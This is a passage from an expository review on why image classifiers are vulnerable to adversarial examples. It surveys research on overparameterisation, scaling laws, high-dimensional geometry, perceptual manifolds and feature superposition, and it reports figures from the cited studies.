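The law gives only a necessary condition. A model with more than $nd$ parameters could be smooth, but training might still produce one that isn't, as the results on implicit bias suggest. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) reports both outcomes in models simple enough to analyse. The paper measures sensitivity as the length of a test input times the length of the gradient at that input, which gives how much the output changes when an attacker alters the input by a given fraction of its length.

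Their first model, random features, is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights while training adjusts only the second. For common activation functions, the model's sensitivity grows at least as fast as the sixth root of the number of training examples, however many neurons it has. Adding neurons can make the law's lower bound on sensitivity arbitrarily small without making the model robust.

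The second model is the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a wide network whose weights barely move during training. If its activation function is even, giving the same output for $x$ and $-x$, its sensitivity matches the law's bound and it becomes robust once $p$ exceeds about $nd$. In experiments with random features on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, sensitivity was much higher with the activation function $\tanh(x)$ than with $x^2$.

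### Wider networks

Studies of how a network's size affects its robustness have produced conflicting results for decades. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) trace the case for smaller networks to a 1993 analysis by Fu and Chen, who argued that removing neurons makes a network less sensitive to small input changes. But Aleksander Madry and colleagues found in 2017 that networks with greater capacity tend to resist PGD attacks better, and Ali Borji replicated this in 2022.

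Gupta and colleagues suspected that failed attacks had made large networks look robust. They used standard training on three designs, two for MNIST and a ResNet for CIFAR-10, at ten widths each. They attacked 1,000 test images with PGD in the $L_2$ norm and then with AutoAttack. A diagnostic tool that checks for six known ways an attack can fail found none of them. In all three designs, the wider networks made fewer errors under attack, even where extra width no longer improved clean accuracy. For two of the designs, a sampled estimate of the Lipschitz constant was also lower in the more robust networks, as one would expect if the extra parameters allowed a smoother fit.

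von Berg and colleagues found a similar trend by enlarging the perturbation of each image until the network's answer changed. They used networks that fitted at least 99% of their training labels. The average distance grew with width and then levelled off, though the fully connected networks got only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images right. None of this makes wide networks with standard training robust by the usual benchmark. Crawford and colleagues' ResNet50 is far larger than the small networks in these comparisons, and it still scored 0.7% at 8/255.

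Under adversarial training, widening a network can make it less robust. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) measured perturbation stability, the share of images on which an attack leaves the network's answer unchanged, whether or not that answer is right. Among WideResNet-34 networks trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, wider versions were less stable. Robust accuracy requires an answer that is both correct and stable, so much of a wider network's accuracy gain on clean images can disappear under attack. The paper's theoretical explanation is that the Lipschitz constant near the data tends to increase with width.

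Theoretical work has also found that extra parameters can reduce robustness. Hamed Hassani and Adel Javanmard studied adversarial training of random-features models and found that heavy overparameterisation can increase the error under attack, which they call a "curse of overparametrization". Bombari and colleagues cite the same finding for adversarially trained linear models. Ribeiro and Schön, who also studied linear models, found that extra parameters can make a model either more robust or more brittle. These results are consistent with the universal law, which limits how smooth a small model can be but doesn't guarantee that a large one will be smooth.

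### Larger models and more data

The most robust image classifiers are large, but they also train on far more data than ordinary ones. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated the two effects for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificially generated images, and fitted the loss with the formula

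$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. The first term falls as the model grows, and the second as the dataset grows. Neither reduces $E$. The constants $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the generated images.

With good images, the best way to use more computation was to increase the size of the model and the dataset at about the same rate. The previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more data with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. Using more computation to enlarge both the model and the dataset raised the score to 73.71%.

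The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however large the model and dataset become. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute this limit to attacks that change some images so much that people can't recognize the original class either. Reaching 90% with their method would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors available in 2024.

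Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 98 CIFAR-10 models that the RobustBench leaderboard ranks at 8/255. The best has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. It uses the same WideResNet-94-16 architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, so the extra 1.6 points of robust accuracy did not come from a bigger network.

These robust models have far fewer than $nd$ parameters. With 100 million training images, $nd$ is about 307 billion, nearly a thousand times the size of the largest network in the scaling study. This is consistent with the law, which requires $nd$ parameters for models that fit noisy training data. Those runs used a constant supply of new images, so the network saw each image only once and had little opportunity to fit noise in its label.

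### Small models are brittle too

Small models can also be brittle, so brittleness does not require surplus parameters. In 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues used gradients to attack support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin, on handwritten digits and malicious PDF files. Some of these classifiers were linear, with one weight per input feature. Szegedy and colleagues also attacked a linear digit classifier. In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues extended such attacks to logistic regression, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

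The universal law explains why some small models are brittle. A linear model has about as many parameters as dimensions, so the bound reduces to $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. Such a model can fit 3,000 noisy examples in 3,072 dimensions exactly, but the bound on its Lipschitz constant is about 55, before constants. Bombari and colleagues make the general point that a linear regression model that fits all its noisy data cannot be robust. But the law applies only to models that fit the noise, and Szegedy and colleagues' classifier could not fit all its training digits. A shortage of parameters therefore can't be the whole explanation either.

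### The same network on different data

The robustified training set of Ilyas and colleagues tests whether overparameterisation is enough on its own to make a model vulnerable. With the same ResNet-50 architecture and standard training, replacing the original CIFAR-10 images with the robustified ones raised robust accuracy by almost 44 points at an $L_2$ budget of 0.25. Engstrom and colleagues therefore reject any claim that overparameterisation makes models vulnerable regardless of the dataset.

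The gap between the two networks is also hard to explain by the ratio of parameters to data. Both networks have the same $p$, and both datasets have the same number of images and pixels, so $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is identical. Rebuilding the images might have changed their effective dimension or label noise, but the formula alone does not explain so large a gap.

The counterexample refutes only the claim that overparameterisation makes networks brittle on every dataset. Someone can still hold that it makes them brittle on ordinary photographs, because an adversarially trained network determined which features the robustified images contain. Under a stronger attack, the network trained on robustified images is also about as brittle as an ordinary one. Crawford and colleagues' replication scored only 2.0% at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with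 an $L_2$ length of about 1.7, more than three times the largest budget in the original test.

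## The view that high-dimensional geometry is to blame

The universal law relates robustness to the number of input dimensions as well as the number of parameters. Other explanations attribute brittleness directly to the number of dimensions. An attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, and distances in so many dimensions behave very differently from distances in three.

### Many small changes

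Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy gave the simplest version of the argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A linear classifier computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ and answers with its sign. An attacker who may move each of the $n$ input values by up to $\varepsilon$ does the most damage by moving every value in the direction that its weight makes harmful. This changes the score by

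$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. If $m$ is 0.05 and the budget is 8/255, the score changes by 0.016 with ten inputs and by 4.8 with 3,072. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and, with 3,072 equal-sized weights, typically move the score by only 0.09.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier (logistic regression) that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With a budget of 0.25 of the pixel range, the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because designers choose components such as ReLUs that behave almost linearly and are therefore easy to train. The worst possible attack on a linear model is a single step of size $\varepsilon$ along the sign of the gradient. This attack fooled a deep network on 89.4% of digits, with an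 average confidence of 97.6%. It also fooled a network of radial basis functions, which respond only near a stored point, on 55.4% of digits. That network's average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%, but such networks generalise poorly, and deeper versions proved hard to train.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score also grows with $n$, so the attack need not become more powerful in relative terms. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling either classifier on 99% of the digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel. They also described a linear classifier that had 10,000 inputs but no adversarial examples. It distinguished images whose right half was black from images whose right half was white, with random noise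 in the left half. The classifier learned to ignore the noise, so an attacker could change its answer only by visibly turning the right half grey.

The two positions are compatible, because vulnerability depends on how the attacker's budget compares with the difference between the classes in each pixel. Suppose each pixel averages 0.01 above a midpoint in one class and 0.01 below it in the other, with independent noise of 0.2. Ten pixels give an accuracy of 56%, and 3,072 pixels give 99.7%. But a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, is about three times the 0.01 offset, so an attack reduces the 99.7% accuracy to almost zero. High dimension lets a classifier become accurate by adding up differences smaller than the attacker's budget. Enlarging a digit doesn't change the vulnerability, because the difference per pixel between a 3 and a 7 stays the same.

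There is also evidence against the claim that deep networks are nearly linear between an image and its adversarial version. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their adversarial versions lie in different regions, and that a network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Neighbouring regions could still have similar slopes, so a looser version of the claim might still be true. But Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks with many small steps work better than single-step ones, which suggests that the slope changes along the way.

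### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that images fill only a thin part of pixel space. Imagine two groups of dots on a sheet of paper lying on a table, and a second sheet that cuts through the first along a line between the groups. If the second sheet stands upright, the dots are far from it. If it leans almost flat, it still separates the groups, but it passes just above or below every dot.

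They measured the lean by comparing a linear classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, whose weight vector points from one class average to the other. If the boundary passes midway between the averages and its weight vector deviates by an angle $\delta$, the distance from each average to the boundary shrinks by a factor of $\cos\delta$. Tilting barely affects accuracy if the data hardly vary in the direction of the tilt. For normally distributed data, tilting from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes this share of the answers:

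$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\!\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\tan\theta_2\Big) - \arctan\!\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\tan\theta_1\Big)\right].$$

Here $v_z$ is the variance along the direction of the tilt and $v_\perp$ is the variance along the classifier's original direction. If $v_z$ is a millionth of $v_\perp$, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the answers, but it can reduce the boundary's distance from the class averages to a sixth of what it was.

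A classifier may tilt because a low-variance direction helps to predict the label, as measurement B did in the earlier two-feature example. Tanay and Griffin emphasised another cause, overfitting. They replaced 5% of the black-and-white images with noise, which no rule can classify reliably. A suitably regularised classifier did not fit some of these noise images and deviated by 3 degrees. Without regularisation, the classifier fitted every training image and deviated by 87 degrees, and the perturbations that made it misclassify images were faint and looked like noise. This is a linear counterpart of Nakkiran's experiment with wrong labels. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation increased the angle from 4 to 83 degrees.

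Regularisation helps only if it measures distance in pixels. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits so that every direction had the same variance, a regularised classifier with only a 1.5% error rate failed after changes of about $10^{-18}$. They suspected that deep networks have a curved version of the same tilt. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing this tilt.

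### Concentration of measure

Both explanations so far depend on how a particular classifier weighs its inputs. Other researchers have proved theorems that cover every classifier, using a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. On a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, a random point typically lies about $1/\sqrt n$ from any given equator. In 500 dimensions that is about 0.045, so almost all of the surface is close to that equator. A half-sphere is therefore close to almost every point, and the isoperimetric inequality shows that any other region covering half the surface is close to at least as many points.

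Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied this to small sets of errors. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points to tell a sphere of radius 1 from a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. They then searched for errors with a version of PGD that stays on the sphere, so that the correct answer never changes. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

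They also proved that, whatever the model, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most of order

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\mu$ is the error rate on that sphere and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In 500 dimensions, this gives about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million. Making errors ten thousand times rarer only doubles the distance. Sixty networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, all came close to this limit.

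One of the designs shows how a model can be almost always right and still easy to fool. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$, and the model classifies every point correctly if each of the 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, the model made no errors on random test points, although most of its coefficients were outside this range. A random point's length is spread over all 500 axes, so coefficients that are too high cancel those that are too low. An attacker can cause an error by shifting the point's length onto the axes where the coefficients are too high.

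With unlimited training data, the same design learned a perfect boundary, so adversarial examples are not inevitable on this task. But when Gilmer and colleagues started it from a perfect boundary where the loss could still be lowered, standard training introduced errors within 1,000 steps, because it reduced the average loss while increasing the worst-case loss.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that applies even to classifiers that make no errors on ordinary data. Each class is a probability distribution over the unit cube, the set of images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. With probability at least

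$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

a random image from that class is either already misclassified or within an $L_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ of an image with a different answer. The constant $U$ is the highest density the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If the class fills the cube evenly, $U$ is 1, and at least 99.3% of its images are within a distance of 1. That is less than 2% of the cube's diagonal for images the size of CIFAR-10's.

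Similar geometry makes even untrained networks vulnerable. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth and any width, with random weights, have adversarial examples. These networks have seen no data, so small changes can flip a network's output even if it has learned no associations. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) points out that isoperimetry explains why adversarial examples are everywhere but not why they are so easy to find. It proves that a single gradient step finds them in fully connected networks with random weights.

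### How real images differ

The cube theorem is useful only if $U$ is small, meaning that each class is spread out. Suppose that the images in one CIFAR-10 class used only half the range of each pixel value. The density of that class would be at least $2^{3072}$, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until $\varepsilon$ reached about 26. Two completely random images are only about 23 apart. The theorem is also weak for the $L_\infty$ norm. It requires the same $\varepsilon$ there, but an $L_\infty$ budget of 1 already lets an attacker replace the entire image. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data, more than its dimension, causes the vulnerability.

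Gilmer and colleagues tried to extend their theorem to the handwritten digits of MNIST, and found that the geometry of the data allows far more robustness than networks achieve. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and lay along the direction in which the digits vary most. The average digit was 6.59 from this set, but only 1.3 from the nearest error of an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%. The network's errors are therefore about five times closer than its error rate requires.

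In 2023, Ambar Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added. Such a classifier does exist if the classes are also far enough apart. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues checked whether real photographs meet the first condition. For each class, they measured the volume of a box that is aligned with the main directions in which the class's images vary and contains all of them. In photographs of vegetable seeds, the volume was about $e^{-0.8n}$ at 32 by 32 pixels and $e^{-2.9n}$ at 96 by 96. These numbers are rough because they expanded a few hundred originals per class into at least 30,000 images by flipping, rotating and filtering them. But if classes are even roughly this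 compact, the cube theorem gives no guarantee at realistic perturbation budgets.

They then measured the effect of changing only the resolution. They shrank high-resolution photographs to four sizes and trained separate networks at each size on three tasks: naming vegetable seeds, naming dishes, and identifying which image generator made a picture. With four architectures and four levels of defence, this came to 192 networks. For each network, they found the smallest change that fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows their results for the most robust network at each size, converted into a typical change per pixel value and a total $L_2$ length.

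| Task | Change per value, 64 × 64 | Change per value, 400 × 400 | Total length, 64 × 64 | Total length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Dishes | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Image generators | 2.2/255 | 0.5/255 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The attacks became less visible at higher resolution, because each pixel had to change less. The total length of the change still grew, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6. It would have grown about sixfold if each pixel had needed the same change at every size, as with Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits. It would have stayed constant if the cube theorem had applied with a fixed $U$. The photographs behaved differently from the digits, perhaps because enlarging an image adds pixels but no detail, whereas a sharper photograph gives a network more weak patterns to add up.

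Targeted attacks, which force a chosen wrong answer, followed the same trend. On the seeds, they took 3.8 times the mean squared change of an untargeted attack at the lowest resolution and 2.3 times at the highest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that high dimension makes attacks easier, but they leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the space, the distribution of real images or the design of neural networks.

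### Limits of data and computation

High dimension can also make robustness harder to learn. In 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust classification can require many more examples than ordinary classification. In their model of two bell-shaped classes in $d$ dimensions, a single example can be enough for high accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly as $\sqrt d$.

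For example, suppose there are 3,072 measurements, each averaging $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with noise of 3.7. A learner that uses one labelled example as its weight vector classifies more than 99.9% of new inputs correctly. The example's noise causes few errors on new inputs, because it is unrelated to their noise. But the example's noise also makes the weights large, and an attacker can exploit every one of them. If the attacker can move each measurement by 0.5, accuracy drops to about 2%. Under the same attack, a learner that averages five examples keeps about 95% accuracy, and one that averages twenty is almost perfect. Salvatore and colleagues take the success of adversarial training with artificially generated images as evidence of the same need for data.

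A learner can fail to be robust even when it has enough data and a robust classifier exists. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues proved this, also in 2018, by constructing a classification task in which a simple linear rule is accurate but fragile. A modest number of examples contains enough information to identify a robust classifier. But finding it takes an impractical amount of computation for any algorithm that learns only from averages over the data, as most methods used in practice do. The task is artificial, and nobody has shown that photographs pose the same difficulty.

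### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues also blame high dimension, but not that of the images. They blame the dimension of the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class:

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > p_0\}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of input values, $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$, and the threshold $p_0$ is usually 0.9. To sample from this set, they start with an image of uniform random noise, change the pixels by gradient ascent to raise the probability of the class, and keep every value between 0 and 1. They stop as soon as the probability passes the threshold. Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio,

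$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances of the samples along their main axes. It equals 1 if the samples vary along a single axis and $D$ if they vary equally along all of them. A second measure estimates dimension from each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high.

For a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the real photographs in a class. The second measure gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard ResNet-50 and about 20 for photographs. Since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment"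 between human and machine perception. In their view, a network's "cat" region fills so much of the space that every dog photograph lies close to it.

They illustrate the idea with a class region shaped like a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid, placed at random in the cube. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big(0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac d6} - R\Big)^2,$$

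where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and it vanishes as $d$ approaches $D$. In a simulation with 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. Even the lower figure is a distance of about 7, four times the longest perturbation that a budget of 8/255 allows, so the model reproduces the trend but not the size of real adversarial perturbations.

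The pattern also appears in CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions rather than to sort them into fixed classes. CLIP scores each pairing by the cosine similarity of two internal vectors. Photographs of cats score about 0.3 against a vague prompt such as "an image of a cat", and random noise scores about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that scored at least 0.6. For prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom", the images they found looked like noise and had a participation ratio above 135,000. They got the same result for the meaningless prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The high dimension therefore doesn't depend on which concept the prompt describes, or on whether it describes one.

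Earlier work had found that networks confidently classify noise. Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a CIFAR-10 network, which gave some class a probability above one half in 93.4% of cases. The network classified about half of these images as frogs and none as airplanes, but after one gradient step towards "airplane", it classified about a quarter of them as airplanes.

Salvatore and colleagues predicted that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds that lie further from random images. They found both trends across 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to over 70%, although nobody had trained these networks to reduce the dimension. The squared distance from random noise rose from almost zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far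 above that of photographs. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, samples from the lowest-dimensional classes, with ratios of 80 to 140, looked like recognisable horses, dogs and deer. The ImageNet networks followed the same trends.

### Does high dimension cause the fragility?

The correlation may be partly built into the measurement. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is 3,072 before the search begins. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny change makes it confidently classify the noise as "cat", and the samples remain almost pure noise. A high participation ratio and a short distance would then both result from the network's fragility. The variances of the samples support this reading, since in standard networks they cluster around 0.1 in nearly all directions, close to uniform noise's variance of $1/12$, or 0.083.

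The strict mathematical dimension of these sets cannot distinguish one network from another. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so when an image is above the threshold, all images close enough to it are too. Every non-empty perceptual manifold therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions, however robust the network. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread, which depends on where the search starts and stops as well as on the shape of the set.

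A high participation ratio does not guarantee that attacks will succeed, either. One of the adversarially trained networks had a robust accuracy of 43%, yet its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. The ratio for frogs was almost as high as in the standard network, whose robust accuracy was 0%.

Salvatore and colleagues also tried starting the search from photographs instead of noise. The distances to the "truck" region were slightly shorter, but networks that were far from it by one measure were also far by the other, so distance from noise is a reasonable guide to distance from real images. This check does not separate distance from dimension, though. They also argue that fragile features alone cannot explain why adversarial training compresses the entire manifold. But a network that ignores fragile patterns would force the search to make larger, more coordinated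 changes, which could reduce the participation ratio even if the ratio has no effect of its own.

A direct test would be to train a network to have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, without showing it any attacks, and measure its robust accuracy. If robustness improved, a defence could work by lowering the dimension. If the dimension fell but the network stayed just as easy to fool, high dimension would be only a symptom of the brittleness.

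## The view that crowded internal representations are to blame

Some researchers think brittleness may come from how a network stores what it has learned. They argue that a hidden layer often represents more features than it has dimensions, which forces the features' directions to overlap, so an attacker can disturb one feature by changing others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this kind of storage, known as superposition, in small networks and linked it to adversarial examples.

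### Three features in two dimensions

A hidden layer turns each input into a list of numbers $h$, its activations. The account assumes that each feature, such as "has wheels", has its own direction $v_i$ in the space of activations, and that the layer adds these directions up in proportion to the strength $a_i$ of each feature. Later layers read feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto its direction. If the directions have length 1, the reading is

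$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from other features. It vanishes if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a plane can hold only two such directions. Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, which gives each pair an inner product of −0.5. Raising one feature by 1 then lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5.

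| Strengths of features 1, 2 and 3 | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| 1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, a ReLU sets the negative readings to zero and recovers the strengths exactly. If each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, two or more appear together in only about 0.03% of inputs. Standard training minimises the average loss, so it hardly penalises errors on these combinations, which an attacker can create on purpose.

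Interference doesn't always change the answer. A classifier that picked the largest of these three readings would always pick the strongest feature, because feature 3 lowers readings 1 and 2 equally. But suppose four classes share the plane, each at right angles to its neighbours, so class 3 is opposite class 1. An input has evidence of 1 for class 1, 0.8 for class 2 and none for the others. Raising the evidence for class 3 to 0.3 lowers reading 1 to 0.7 and leaves reading 2 at 0.8. The classifier now picks class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence.

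### Crowding and robustness in small networks

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. With five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features if all of them were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

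Elhage and colleagues then attacked larger networks of this kind with $L_2$ perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. As superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Unlike explanations based on overfitting, this account implies that more data would not help, because superposition is the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data. They were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

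A rough calculation suggests that crowding among the classes contributes little. If $n$ features are spread as evenly as possible over $m$ dimensions, the worst-case change to the feature strengths moves a reading by $\sqrt{n/m}$ times the $L_2$ length of that change. ResNet-18 reads 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 dimensions, so the factor is only about 1.4. A larger effect would require far more hidden features than dimensions, or interference that builds up from layer to layer.

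Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that it does build up, and that superposition may even be the main cause of adversarial examples. They first repeated the small-network experiment with 100 features, 20 dimensions and a stronger attack, training 30 networks on data of varying sparsity. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs being attacked, but they expect this to hide the effect, since sparser inputs leave fewer active ReLUs for an attack to work through.

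Gorton and Lewis next trained networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks did. In one pair they compared directly, the average overlap was twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained networks often resisted attacks better than would be expected from their remaining superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

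Superposition is harder to measure in a real network because nobody has a list of its features. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In ResNet18s trained on ImageNet, the approximation was more accurate for adversarially trained networks than for a standard one. PGD attacks raised the average number of active dictionary directions in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many features at once.

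Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation for the more accurate approximation except reduced superposition. Even if they are right, the reduction may be a by-product of robustness. Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes a network ignore fragile features, which would leave it with fewer features to store. To test whether reduced superposition causes robustness, researchers would need to change the superposition in a real network and measure its robustness, which Gorton and Lewis had no way to do.

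### Predicting the attack

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) controlled the crowding by limiting the number of dimensions available for storing classes. They began with an artificial task in which each input contains numbers that count as evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. The network compresses the input into $m$ dimensions with a matrix $W_e$, then computes a score for each class $c$ by projecting the compressed input onto a class direction $w_c$. Because the labeling rule is exact, they could check that the correct label stayed the same when an attack fooled the network.

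The best attack has a simple formula. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the hidden activations by $W_e\delta$, which changes the score of a target class $t$ relative to the original class $s$ by

$$(w_t - w_s) \cdot W_e\,\delta.$$

For a fixed $L_2$ length, this is largest when

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s).$$

The attack therefore changes each input value in proportion to the overlap between that value's stored direction and $w_t - w_s$. Superposition causes the attack to change evidence for seemingly unrelated classes, in addition to evidence for the two classes involved.

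Perturbations found by PGD closely matched the direction this formula predicts. Their average cosine similarity to it was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of about zero.

This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula holds for any network of this linear form, crowded or not, and PGD follows the gradient. The experiments that vary the crowding are more informative. With one dimension per class, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, robust accuracy fell:

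| Size of hidden layer | One class per dimension | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1% and ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%, so any difficulty added by extra classes can't explain the difference. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class direction to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes left that class's evidence unchanged. In the same setting, attacks transferred better between networks that arranged their classes similarly.

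### Tests on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and combine information across them, with a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they estimated how much the perturbation changed each class's score and compared this with the overlap between that class's direction and $w_t - w_s$. They excluded the original and target classes because those would match by construction. In one attack that changed the predicted class from truck to car, the perturbation also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as expected from the overlaps.

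The CIFAR-10 results below use a budget of 2/255. The correlation measures how well the overlaps predicted the effect on the other classes.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

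The correlation also rose with crowding on CIFAR-100, from 0.34 with 100 dimensions to 0.61 with 20. It rose in ResNet-50 networks too, whose clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed above 94% even with two dimensions. Some of this trend is unavoidable, because with a two-dimensional bottleneck, two numbers determine all ten scores, so an attack that moves two of the scores largely determines how the rest change.

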